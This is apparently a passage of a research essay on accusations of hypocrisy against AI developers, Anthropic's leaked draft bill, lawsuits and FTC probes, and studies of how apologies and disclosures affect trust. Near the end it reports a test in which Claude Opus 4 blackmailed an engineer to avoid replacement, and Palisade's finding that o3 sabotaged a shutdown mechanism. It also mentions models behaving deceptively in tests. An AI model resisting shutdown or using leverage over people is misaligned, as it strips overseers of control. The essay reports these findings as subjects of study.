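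Sacks accused Anthropic of having a hidden motive, not of breaking a promise. Anthropic was openly doing what it had always said it would do. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

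The contents of the rules are better evidence than either side's account of its motives. The main duties in Senate Bill 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic and spare nearly all startups. Supporting the bill would be an odd way to keep small competitors out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safety rules. A rival committee that wants lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million. A cynic could answer that the $20 million also buys influence over what the rules contain, and a year after Sacks's accusation a leaked document made that answer more plausible.

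The document, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, was a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

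The most detailed criticism came from the journalist Shakeel Hashim. His article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome inspections. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators' findings. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

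The draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. But Hashim found some parts better than FRONTIER, including those on company security and models escaping containment.

According to The American Bazaar (2026), Anthropic had publicly argued in June that Congress should not block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Whether the draft contradicts this position depends on what "rigorous" means. Critics complained that Anthropic offered the states too little in return for overriding their laws. They could hardly object to the override alone, since the FRONTIER Act would also override similar state laws.

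Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first described the draft as Anthropic's published proposals and called them "sensible policies". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later, longer answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company would eventually like. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

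The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that a company that circulates a bill shows what it wants, or at least what it would accept, and that Cimino had conceded details without recognising the main problem. On 7 December Amodei admitted to mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of his own motives, but it raises doubts about how Anthropic supervises its lobbying.

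Sacks thought Anthropic wanted strict rules to hurt its competitors, and the safety advocates thought it wanted weak rules to protect itself. Both explanations assume self-interest, so people who already suspect that companies propose rules for their own benefit, as 43% of Americans did in Verasight's June survey, can interpret almost any proposal that way. A company can answer this suspicion better by supporting rules that clearly go against its interests than by explaining its intentions.

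### The week of two Anthropic stories

Anthropic published its weaker framework on 24 February 2026, the same day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. By the weekend, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. If the framework angered many people, their reaction was too small to notice amid the surge in new users.

Perhaps the public reacts to concrete, morally charged choices, while specialists react to procedural ones. Surveillance and killer robots need little explanation. To see why the framework mattered, someone had to know that it existed, what a capability threshold was, and why a pause by one company might matter, all of which specialists already knew.

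The other cases fit this idea only partly. Weapons are a highly charged moral subject, yet there is little sign that Google's customers punished it for dropping its pledge. A year later, when some Americans were abandoning ChatGPT over a military contract, downloads of Google's Gemini rose. Taking money from people Amodei himself described as dictators is also easy to understand, but it mostly produced critical articles. Specialists did not focus only on procedure. Many took sides in the Pentagon dispute, and the procedures they objected to in the draft bill would determine whether anyone could stop a dangerous model.

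The difference between permissions and acts may explain more. When Google deleted its pledge and Anthropic its pause commitment, each gave itself permission to do something later, and no one could point to a weapon or a disaster that had resulted. OpenAI signed a contract with a government that had just punished its competitor. A permission may become a scandal only when the company uses it. If Anthropic released a model that its old framework would have held back, and that model hurt people, the February 2026 change would probably get far more attention than it did at the time.

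Media coverage is a simpler explanation, since people can't react to news they haven't heard. The president attacked Anthropic by name, the government punished it, and the story continued in court for months. The two chief executives' quarrel also made news. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called Altman's statements "straight up lies" in a leaked memo and later apologised for its tone. The framework story reached the *Wall Street Journal* and a video games magazine as well as specialist newsletters, but it didn't involve the president and coverage didn't last into a second week. However, a handful of articles can't show how many people heard each story.

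The Pentagon dispute also hid any anger at Anthropic by giving people a reason to like the company in the same week. Anyone who wanted to quit Claude over the framework would have had to do so just as its main competitor was looking worse.

An experiment could separate these explanations by ensuring that every participant heard the news. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about either the framework change or a military contract, in texts of equal length about the same company, and then ask how hypocritical the company seemed. If the two texts produced similar reactions, the difference in February was probably due to coverage. The wording could also affect the results, since "Anthropic revised its scaling policy" sounds procedural, while "Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if it could not make its models safe" describes the same event and sounds like a betrayal. A third group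 could read the second version, which would show how much of the difference between specialists and the public comes from how the change is described.

### How the charge reaches courts and regulators

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing more advanced models. The groups are suing under a California law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 13 November.

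Much of the case comes from the defendants' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably end the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and quotes a document Anthropic filed for its planned public share offering two days before the complaint. That document warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

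In their lawsuit, the non-profits agree with the executives' warnings. After listing them, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Sacks had dismissed the same kind of warning as a sales tactic, but the non-profits treat it as an admission that the companies know the danger and carry on anyway.

The suit could discourage executives from warning about the dangers of their models. The non-profits would have had much less to quote from a company that had always called its models harmless, and if executives' warnings become evidence against them in court, their lawyers will advise them to give fewer. People who rely on developers to reveal dangers could then learn less, although laws that require disclosure would limit the loss.

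Cooperating on caution also carries legal risk. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development. Within two months, the same companies faced both this lawsuit and one for failing to stop.

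The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which comes close to treating hypocrisy itself as an offence. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could compare the marketing with the internal records to find out whether what the companies told customers about safety contradicted what they knew.

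Deception in this legal sense is narrower than hypocrisy because it covers only claims that would matter to a customer's decision, so a broken promise to humanity might not count. It is also broader, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and a hidden motive is the hardest part of most hypocrisy charges to prove. On the day the FTC sent its demands, several state attorneys general sued OpenAI under similar laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

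On 26 October, while Anthropic was presenting to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had warned those investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The inquiry is weak evidence that perceived hypocrisy prompts regulators to act, although a company that advertises its caution does give a consumer protection agency more claims to check. The inquiry followed a series of incidents in which AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and those incidents would have attracted investigators even if the companies had never mentioned safety. Anthropic had also predicted that an administration hostile to it would scrutinize it disproportionately.

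### Whether the charge changes policy

Sacks used his accusation against the laws as well as against Anthropic. He complained about the "state regulatory frenzy", and when he repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, he again described fear of AI as Anthropic's means of getting the government to act, according to Fortune (2026). He was judging the laws by their sponsor's motive, which is bad reasoning but persuasive to people who know a law only through its sponsor.

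There is little sign that it worked. The administration in which Sacks served tried to override state AI laws, but it had wanted to do so anyway. Charlie Bullock says prominent officials began to take the national security risks seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. By October the administration was demanding immediate reports of AI incidents. Models' demonstrated ability to break into computer systems seems to have influenced officials more than anyone's view of Amodei's sincerity. Similarly, the Hugging Face incident persuaded Engagious' focus groups more than executives' warnings had.

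Legislators have also responded to insiders who made a personal sacrifice. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some members of Congress were "jolted awake". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a mandatory way to shut models down, according to IAPP. The resignation counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing, because the researcher no longer had a product to sell and reported that colleagues privately held the same fear.

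The Pentagon dispute led Senator Adam Schiff and other Senate Democrats to try to write Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into law. According to Feiner's *Senate Democrats are trying to 'codify' Anthropic's red lines*, Schiff did not want to rely on the word of either the Pentagon or AI executives.

The leaked bill put Anthropic "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026), and the company agreed to rewrite part of it. But Anthropic remained part of the negotiations. About a week after the leak, disagreements with the company had stalled a planned Senate bill from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If that report is right, a company that safety advocates were calling hypocritical could still delay a safety bill. Legislators may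 need its expertise or support, whatever they think of its motives.

The advocates who attacked the draft also still supported regulation, but wanted a stronger law. Charlie Bullock had applied the same standard to Congress in July, when he called another federal proposal the best yet on frontier safety but harmful as written because of the state laws it would override. A grudge against Anthropic therefore does not explain his objection to its draft.

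Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic and continued the same kind of work. In October 2026 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier companies altogether. Those who leave can still do alignment research at a university or a non-profit, but they will usually have less computing power and less access to the most capable models.

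## Whether openness, outside checks or changed conduct restores trust

A company can respond to a charge of hypocrisy by explaining itself, by letting outsiders check its claims or by changing its conduct. It can also admit, before anyone accuses it, that its aims conflict. Most of the research on these responses uses invented food, clothing and energy companies. The research also measures opinions of the accused far more often than opinions of a cause.

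### Promises before and after the misconduct

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, who introduced the idea of corporate hypocrisy to marketing research in 2009, ran three studies of companies whose conduct contradicted their statements about social responsibility. In the first study, people saw the company as more hypocritical when its statement came before the misconduct than when it came afterwards. But perceived hypocrisy rose in both cases, so a statement of good intentions could do the company more harm than good. People who thought the company hypocritical also thought it less socially responsible, which lowered their overall opinion of it.

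The order of promise and misconduct may matter because a promise made first raises expectations, which makes the misconduct more disappointing, while a promise made afterwards can look like an attempt to put things right.

*How Temporal Order of Inconsistent CSR Information Affects Consumer Perceptions?* (2021) reports a test of whether the order still matters when the promise and the misconduct concern different subjects. The 239 participants, about nine in ten of them under 40, read about an invented clothing chain that had committed itself to recycling textiles. In some versions the company burned its unsold clothes, and in others it paid its staff less than the minimum wage. Participants gave these average ratings of its hypocrisy on a seven-point scale:

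| | Promise first | Misconduct first |
|---|---|---|
| Burned unsold clothes | 5.61 | 4.66 |
| Underpaid its staff | 4.52 | 4.84 |

When the misconduct contradicted the promise, promising first rather than afterwards raised perceived hypocrisy by 0.95 points, nearly a full standard deviation. When the promise and misconduct were unrelated, the order made no significant difference. The ratings also suggest that promising afterwards removed most of the extra perceived hypocrisy caused by the contradiction. A company that burned clothes and then promised to recycle seemed about as hypocritical as one whose promise was unrelated to its misconduct, though it still scored above the middle of the scale.

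An AI developer that promises outside testing and then skips it is in the worst position in this table. Anthropic's search for investment from Gulf states is harder to classify, because it will look like a contradiction to people who think Anthropic promised to behave well in general, but like an unrelated decision to those who think it promised only to test its models carefully.

*Order of actions mitigates hypocrisy judgments for ingroup more than outgroup members* reports three experiments on judgments of individuals. People were less likely to call someone a hypocrite when the person stated a commitment after the conduct that contradicted it, rather than before. This order helped members of their own group more than outsiders. If the same is true of companies, a new safety commitment after a scandal will reassure a developer's admirers more than its critics.

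### Vague promises and early warnings

In their second study, Wagner and colleagues varied how abstract the company's statement was. The wording could reduce the risk of promising first and make a later promise more effective. A vague statement presumably helps a company that speaks first because later conduct is less likely to contradict it.

This gives companies a bad incentive to make vague promises. A developer that announces "we take safety seriously" risks less than one that announces "outside experts will test every model for a month before release", but only the second promise lets people know what to expect. Critics can interpret a vague promise to cover almost anything, but they will find it harder to prove that the company broke it.

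The third study tested inoculation, the technique of exposing people to a weak form of a criticism so that they resist the full version later. The company's inoculation message reduced perceived hypocrisy and its consequences, whether the promise came before or after the misconduct.

This agrees with Jordan and colleagues' finding that people forgive hypocrites who have admitted their failings. But a warning could reduce perceived hypocrisy either by correcting a false impression, so that people trust the company only as much as it deserves, or by making people resist criticism in general, including criticism that is correct. A successful warning therefore does not prove that the public is better informed.

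A general warning that commitments may change also does little to prepare people for a particular change. AI companies' safety frameworks openly allow for revision, but a reader who knows only that a document may change can't tell which promise will be dropped or why. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that if governments and competitors did not follow its example, it would drop its commitment to pause. The change in 2026 would then have surprised fewer people, but the commitment would also have been less impressive when Anthropic made it.

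### Explaining and apologising afterwards

The best response may depend on whether the company meant to do wrong. In a 2022 experiment, 420 people, almost two thirds of them students, read about an invented Chinese company that claimed to care about food safety or the environment. In the food version, the company either deliberately made food with cheap waste oil or broke a promise for reasons outside its control. In the second case, it gave only 500,000 of a promised 10 million yuan because the departments due to receive the money were corrupt.

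Some participants also read that the company had announced a new donation, either two months before the story broke or two months afterwards. Everyone then rated how willing they were to complain about the company, boycott it or criticise it to others. The averages on a seven-point scale were:

| | New donation before exposure | New donation after exposure | No new donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate failing | 4.30 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
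| Failing outside its control | 2.92 | 3.55 | 3.50 |

After deliberate misconduct, only the later donation helped. People may have seen the earlier one as part of the deception and the later one as an attempt to make amends. When the failure was outside the company's control, only the earlier donation helped, perhaps because it earned the company the benefit of the doubt. BP's advertising seems to have protected the company in a similar way while drivers could still see the oil spill as bad luck.

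The kind of failing mattered more than how the company responded. Hostility was 0.87 points higher on average after deliberate misconduct, although part of that gap must reflect the greater harm, since bad cooking oil is worse than a missing donation. The experiment also provides little evidence about explanations, because the company never apologised or fixed the problem and only gave money to a related cause. Still, the result suggests that a good record will not help a developer much when it deliberately withdraws a promise.

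Apologies may also work less well when someone else has exposed the wrongdoing. In *When apologies backfire*, Grappi, Barbarossa and colleagues (2024) showed 140 British adults a mock newspaper article about a company that had exploited hazelnut pickers and then apologised. When the article said that a real campaign group had exposed the company, attitudes to the company were less favourable (an average of 1.98 out of 7, compared with 2.68 in the other version) and willingness to boycott it was higher (4.61, compared with 4.06).

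Every participant read an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologising was worse than keeping quiet, despite the paper's title. The campaign group may have made the exploitation look worse or more certain. The boycott result is also fragile. If the two groups were about the same size, the raw gap of 0.55 points could easily be chance. It becomes statistically significant only after an adjustment for other answers that participants gave after reading the article, including how serious they thought the wrongdoing was. The difference in attitudes is large enough not to need the adjustment.

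In two larger experiments, with 439 and 503 British adults, Grappi and colleagues found that the apologising company seemed more hypocritical when a campaign group had exposed it. Conservatives saw the company as more deceptive in that case, but liberals did not, perhaps because they were already suspicious of companies.

If exposure by outsiders weakens an apology, a company should confess before anyone finds out. OpenAI did not do this with its exit agreements, nor did Anthropic with its plan to seek Gulf money.

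An apology also seems to work better with a remedy. Grappi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and others, in which people preferred an apology with a remedy to either alone. OpenAI offered both in March 2026, when Altman admitted to rushing the Pentagon deal and the company tightened its limits on surveillance. The backlash soon faded, but it probably would have faded anyway.

A full explanation can fail to restore trust even among readers who understand it, as the specialists' reaction to Anthropic's weaker framework showed. They may have accepted all the company's reasons and still objected, because they had valued the promise on the understanding that Anthropic would keep it even when it became inconvenient.

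### Changing the conduct

The most encouraging result comes from climate research. In March 2016, Attari and colleagues recruited 1,772 Americans to test whether a climate researcher who had used a lot of energy could become credible by using less. Participants imagined attending his talk and then learning about either his flying or his home energy use.

Each story had three versions. In the flying story, he still flew all over the world, had cut down to two trips a year, or had given up flying and spoke by video instead. In the home story, he still had a large house with a high energy bill, had installed efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat, or had moved to a smaller house with better insulation and solar panels.

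The researcher who had changed nothing was about as credible as the researchers in an earlier experiment who used a lot of energy. The partly and completely reformed researchers were both about as credible as researchers who used little energy. Participants' intentions to save energy also recovered. Attari and colleagues conclude that people judge an advocate by current rather than past behaviour.

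It is striking that light bulbs and a thermostat were enough, but "recovered" is slightly misleading. Participants learned of the researcher's old habits and his reform at the same moment, so none of them lost trust in him and then regained it. Somebody who has been angry with a company for a year may be harder to win back. The comparison with low-energy researchers also relies on participants from a different experiment, although the comparison between the reformed and unreformed researchers does not.

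The researcher had an easier task than an AI company would, because he had not lied about his energy use and participants were told as a fact that he had reformed. When a developer announces that it now tests its models properly, the public usually has only the developer's word for it. Some reforms are easier to verify. OpenAI released most of its former employees from their promise not to criticise it, and those people could confirm the release themselves.

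Attari and colleagues did not ask the 1,772 participants about climate policy. In their other experiment, the researcher's extravagance reduced support for his policies only slightly, so changing his behavior could have restored only a little support. An AI company that reformed its conduct could therefore greatly improve its reputation while barely affecting support for AI rules.

### Whether people can use what a company discloses

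Openness can restore trust in a company that deserves it only if people can tell good results from bad ones. Fabisik and Rink (2026), in *Objective vs. Perceived Corporate Greenness*, tested this with carbon emissions. They gave 3,437 people in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland information about three companies each and asked them to rate how green each company was from 1 to 5. They then compared the ratings with the companies' actual positions in the range of emissions.

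Participants could roughly distinguish clean companies from dirty ones, scoring 69% on a measure where 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect sorting. But they rated clean companies as dirtier than they were and dirty companies as cleaner. Some of this error is unavoidable on a five-point scale, because anyone who misjudges a company at the top can only rate it too low. That doesn't explain why the error was larger for clean companies. The pattern was also very different when participants judged companies' size instead of their emissions.

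Total tonnes of carbon dioxide without context were among the least useful figures. People made better judgments when they saw emissions relative to revenue, or the number of households that would emit the same amount, and better still when they also saw the industry median. Seeing real company names made their judgments worse. Seeing the previous year's emissions made no difference, and neither did working in finance or sustainability.

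These results are discouraging for a careful AI developer, which would get less credit than it deserved. Reporting that it had improved since last year might not help, and its famous name could distract readers from the reported results. Giving an industry median is also harder for AI safety than for emissions, because safety has no common unit. A shared set of tests, with results for all major developers side by side, would probably tell the public more than a longer report from any one of them.

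### Lessons in spotting exaggeration

Another approach is to teach people to recognise misleading claims. Dutta-Powell, Rhee and Wodak (2023), in *Two interventions for mitigating the harms of greenwashing on consumer perceptions*, tested two such lessons on 2,352 Australians for the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation. An environmental group paid for the trial.

One group had a lesson on two common greenwashing tricks: boasting about a minor green activity to distract from the main business, and telling customers to reduce their own emissions. In the second group's lesson, people had to think like a greenwashing company and pick the advertisement that would mislead best. A third group had no lesson. Everyone then saw advertisements from three invented energy companies. The first boasted that its offices ran on green energy, the second invited people to calculate their carbon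 footprint, and the third said it created thousands of jobs.

Among people who had no lesson, the two companies that used greenwashing averaged nearly 5 out of 7 for their green credentials, compared with 3.54 for the one that advertised jobs. Greenwashing raised ratings most among people who cared most about the environment, which fits the evidence that BP's green advertising protected it best in green areas. Both lessons lowered the greenwashing companies' ratings by about 0.6 points, but people still leaned slightly towards believing them.

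The lessons also lowered the green rating of the company that had advertised only jobs, though by less, so they made people more suspicious of companies in general as well as better at spotting the tricks. It is still unknown whether the lessons would harm an honest company, because none of the three advertisements made an honest green claim. The jobs company is a poor substitute because it had given people no reason to think it was green, so a lower rating may have been more accurate.

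Campaigners who teach the public to spot safetywashing would face the same problem, because their lessons could make people doubt every safety report. Careful developers would then lose one of the few advantages they get from publishing theirs. Dutta-Powell and colleagues suggest testing whether people can learn to identify misleading claims and still recognise legitimate ones. Researchers could adapt this test to AI by showing participants one thorough and one evasive safety report, then checking whether a lesson widened the gap between the two reports' ratings or just lowered both.

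The lessons did not change how much responsibility people assigned to governments, companies or individuals for dealing with climate change. As in Kolcava's Swiss experiment, people became more suspicious of companies without wanting much more from the government. Dutta-Powell and colleagues also conclude that greenwashing is unlikely to make people think less action is needed, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because all three groups saw the same greenwashing.

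### Anthropic's blackmail disclosure

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report with its new model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. After testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down.

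Reaction was mixed when Anthropic disclosed unflattering test results, including blackmail by its model. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) praised the company's openness and wanted other developers to follow. But she also reported that people called the results "scary" and "alarming", and that some on social media thought they would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. A second test, in which the model contacted the authorities about apparently unethical use, caused particular anger. Headlines about the blackmail spread much further than the fact that the scenario was artificial. Goldman's account is one journalist's impression, so it doesn't measure how many people trusted Anthropic more or less.

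Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report because it did not consider the model advanced enough to need one, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. A developer that says nothing about blackmail can look safer than one that tests for it, even if its model would behave just as badly. A law that made every developer run and publish the same tests would remove this advantage.

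The disclosure may also have affected trust differently from support for safety rules. In the model of demand for regulation, news that an AI system attempted blackmail is evidence about D, the danger, so it can make someone want stricter rules whether she admires Anthropic for publishing the result or blames it for building the system. But people like Ruth's brother could dismiss the report as an advertisement for a powerful product.

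Perhaps the public is the wrong audience for a 120-page report. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Goldman quotes, argued that the people who need this information are specialists like him, who try to keep the technology from doing unintended harm. Everyone else would then depend on specialists and journalists to explain the results. That could work better than expecting voters to read the report, but only if voters trust those specialists and journalists.

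### What an outside check can add

Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies, which gives outsiders an advantage. But an outside check can lower trust as well as raise it. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a website about how it tests its models for danger. Within days, Palisade Research, an outside group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even though testers had told it to allow the shutdown.

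How much a favourable check should raise trust depends on how often a careless company would pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 developers are careful and 60 are careless. A lenient evaluator passes 95% of the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones, which makes 38 and 48. The chance that a developer who passed is careful is then

38 ÷ (38 + 48) = 44%,

barely higher than the 40% that people would have assumed without any check. If a strict evaluator passes only 20% of the careless developers, or 12 of them, the chance rises to

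38 ÷ (38 + 12) = 76%.

The public therefore needs to know how strict the evaluator is as well as whether the company passed. This is another reason to worry about the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. If they competed by being lenient, an honest developer could not convincingly show that it was careful. Evaluators who sometimes publish failures would be more useful to such a company, even though some of those failures would be its own.

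Most Americans (89%) want AI companies to publish safety test results, but this doesn't show that publication would make them trust the companies. Many may want the results because they don't trust the companies. A randomised trial could measure the effect on trust by giving all participants the same favourable test results and varying who vouched for them: the company, an evaluator it paid, or an evaluator the government had chosen. The trial should also measure support for compulsory testing. If a trusted evaluator's approval convinced people that the company was already careful, they might see less need for a law. Research by Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation.
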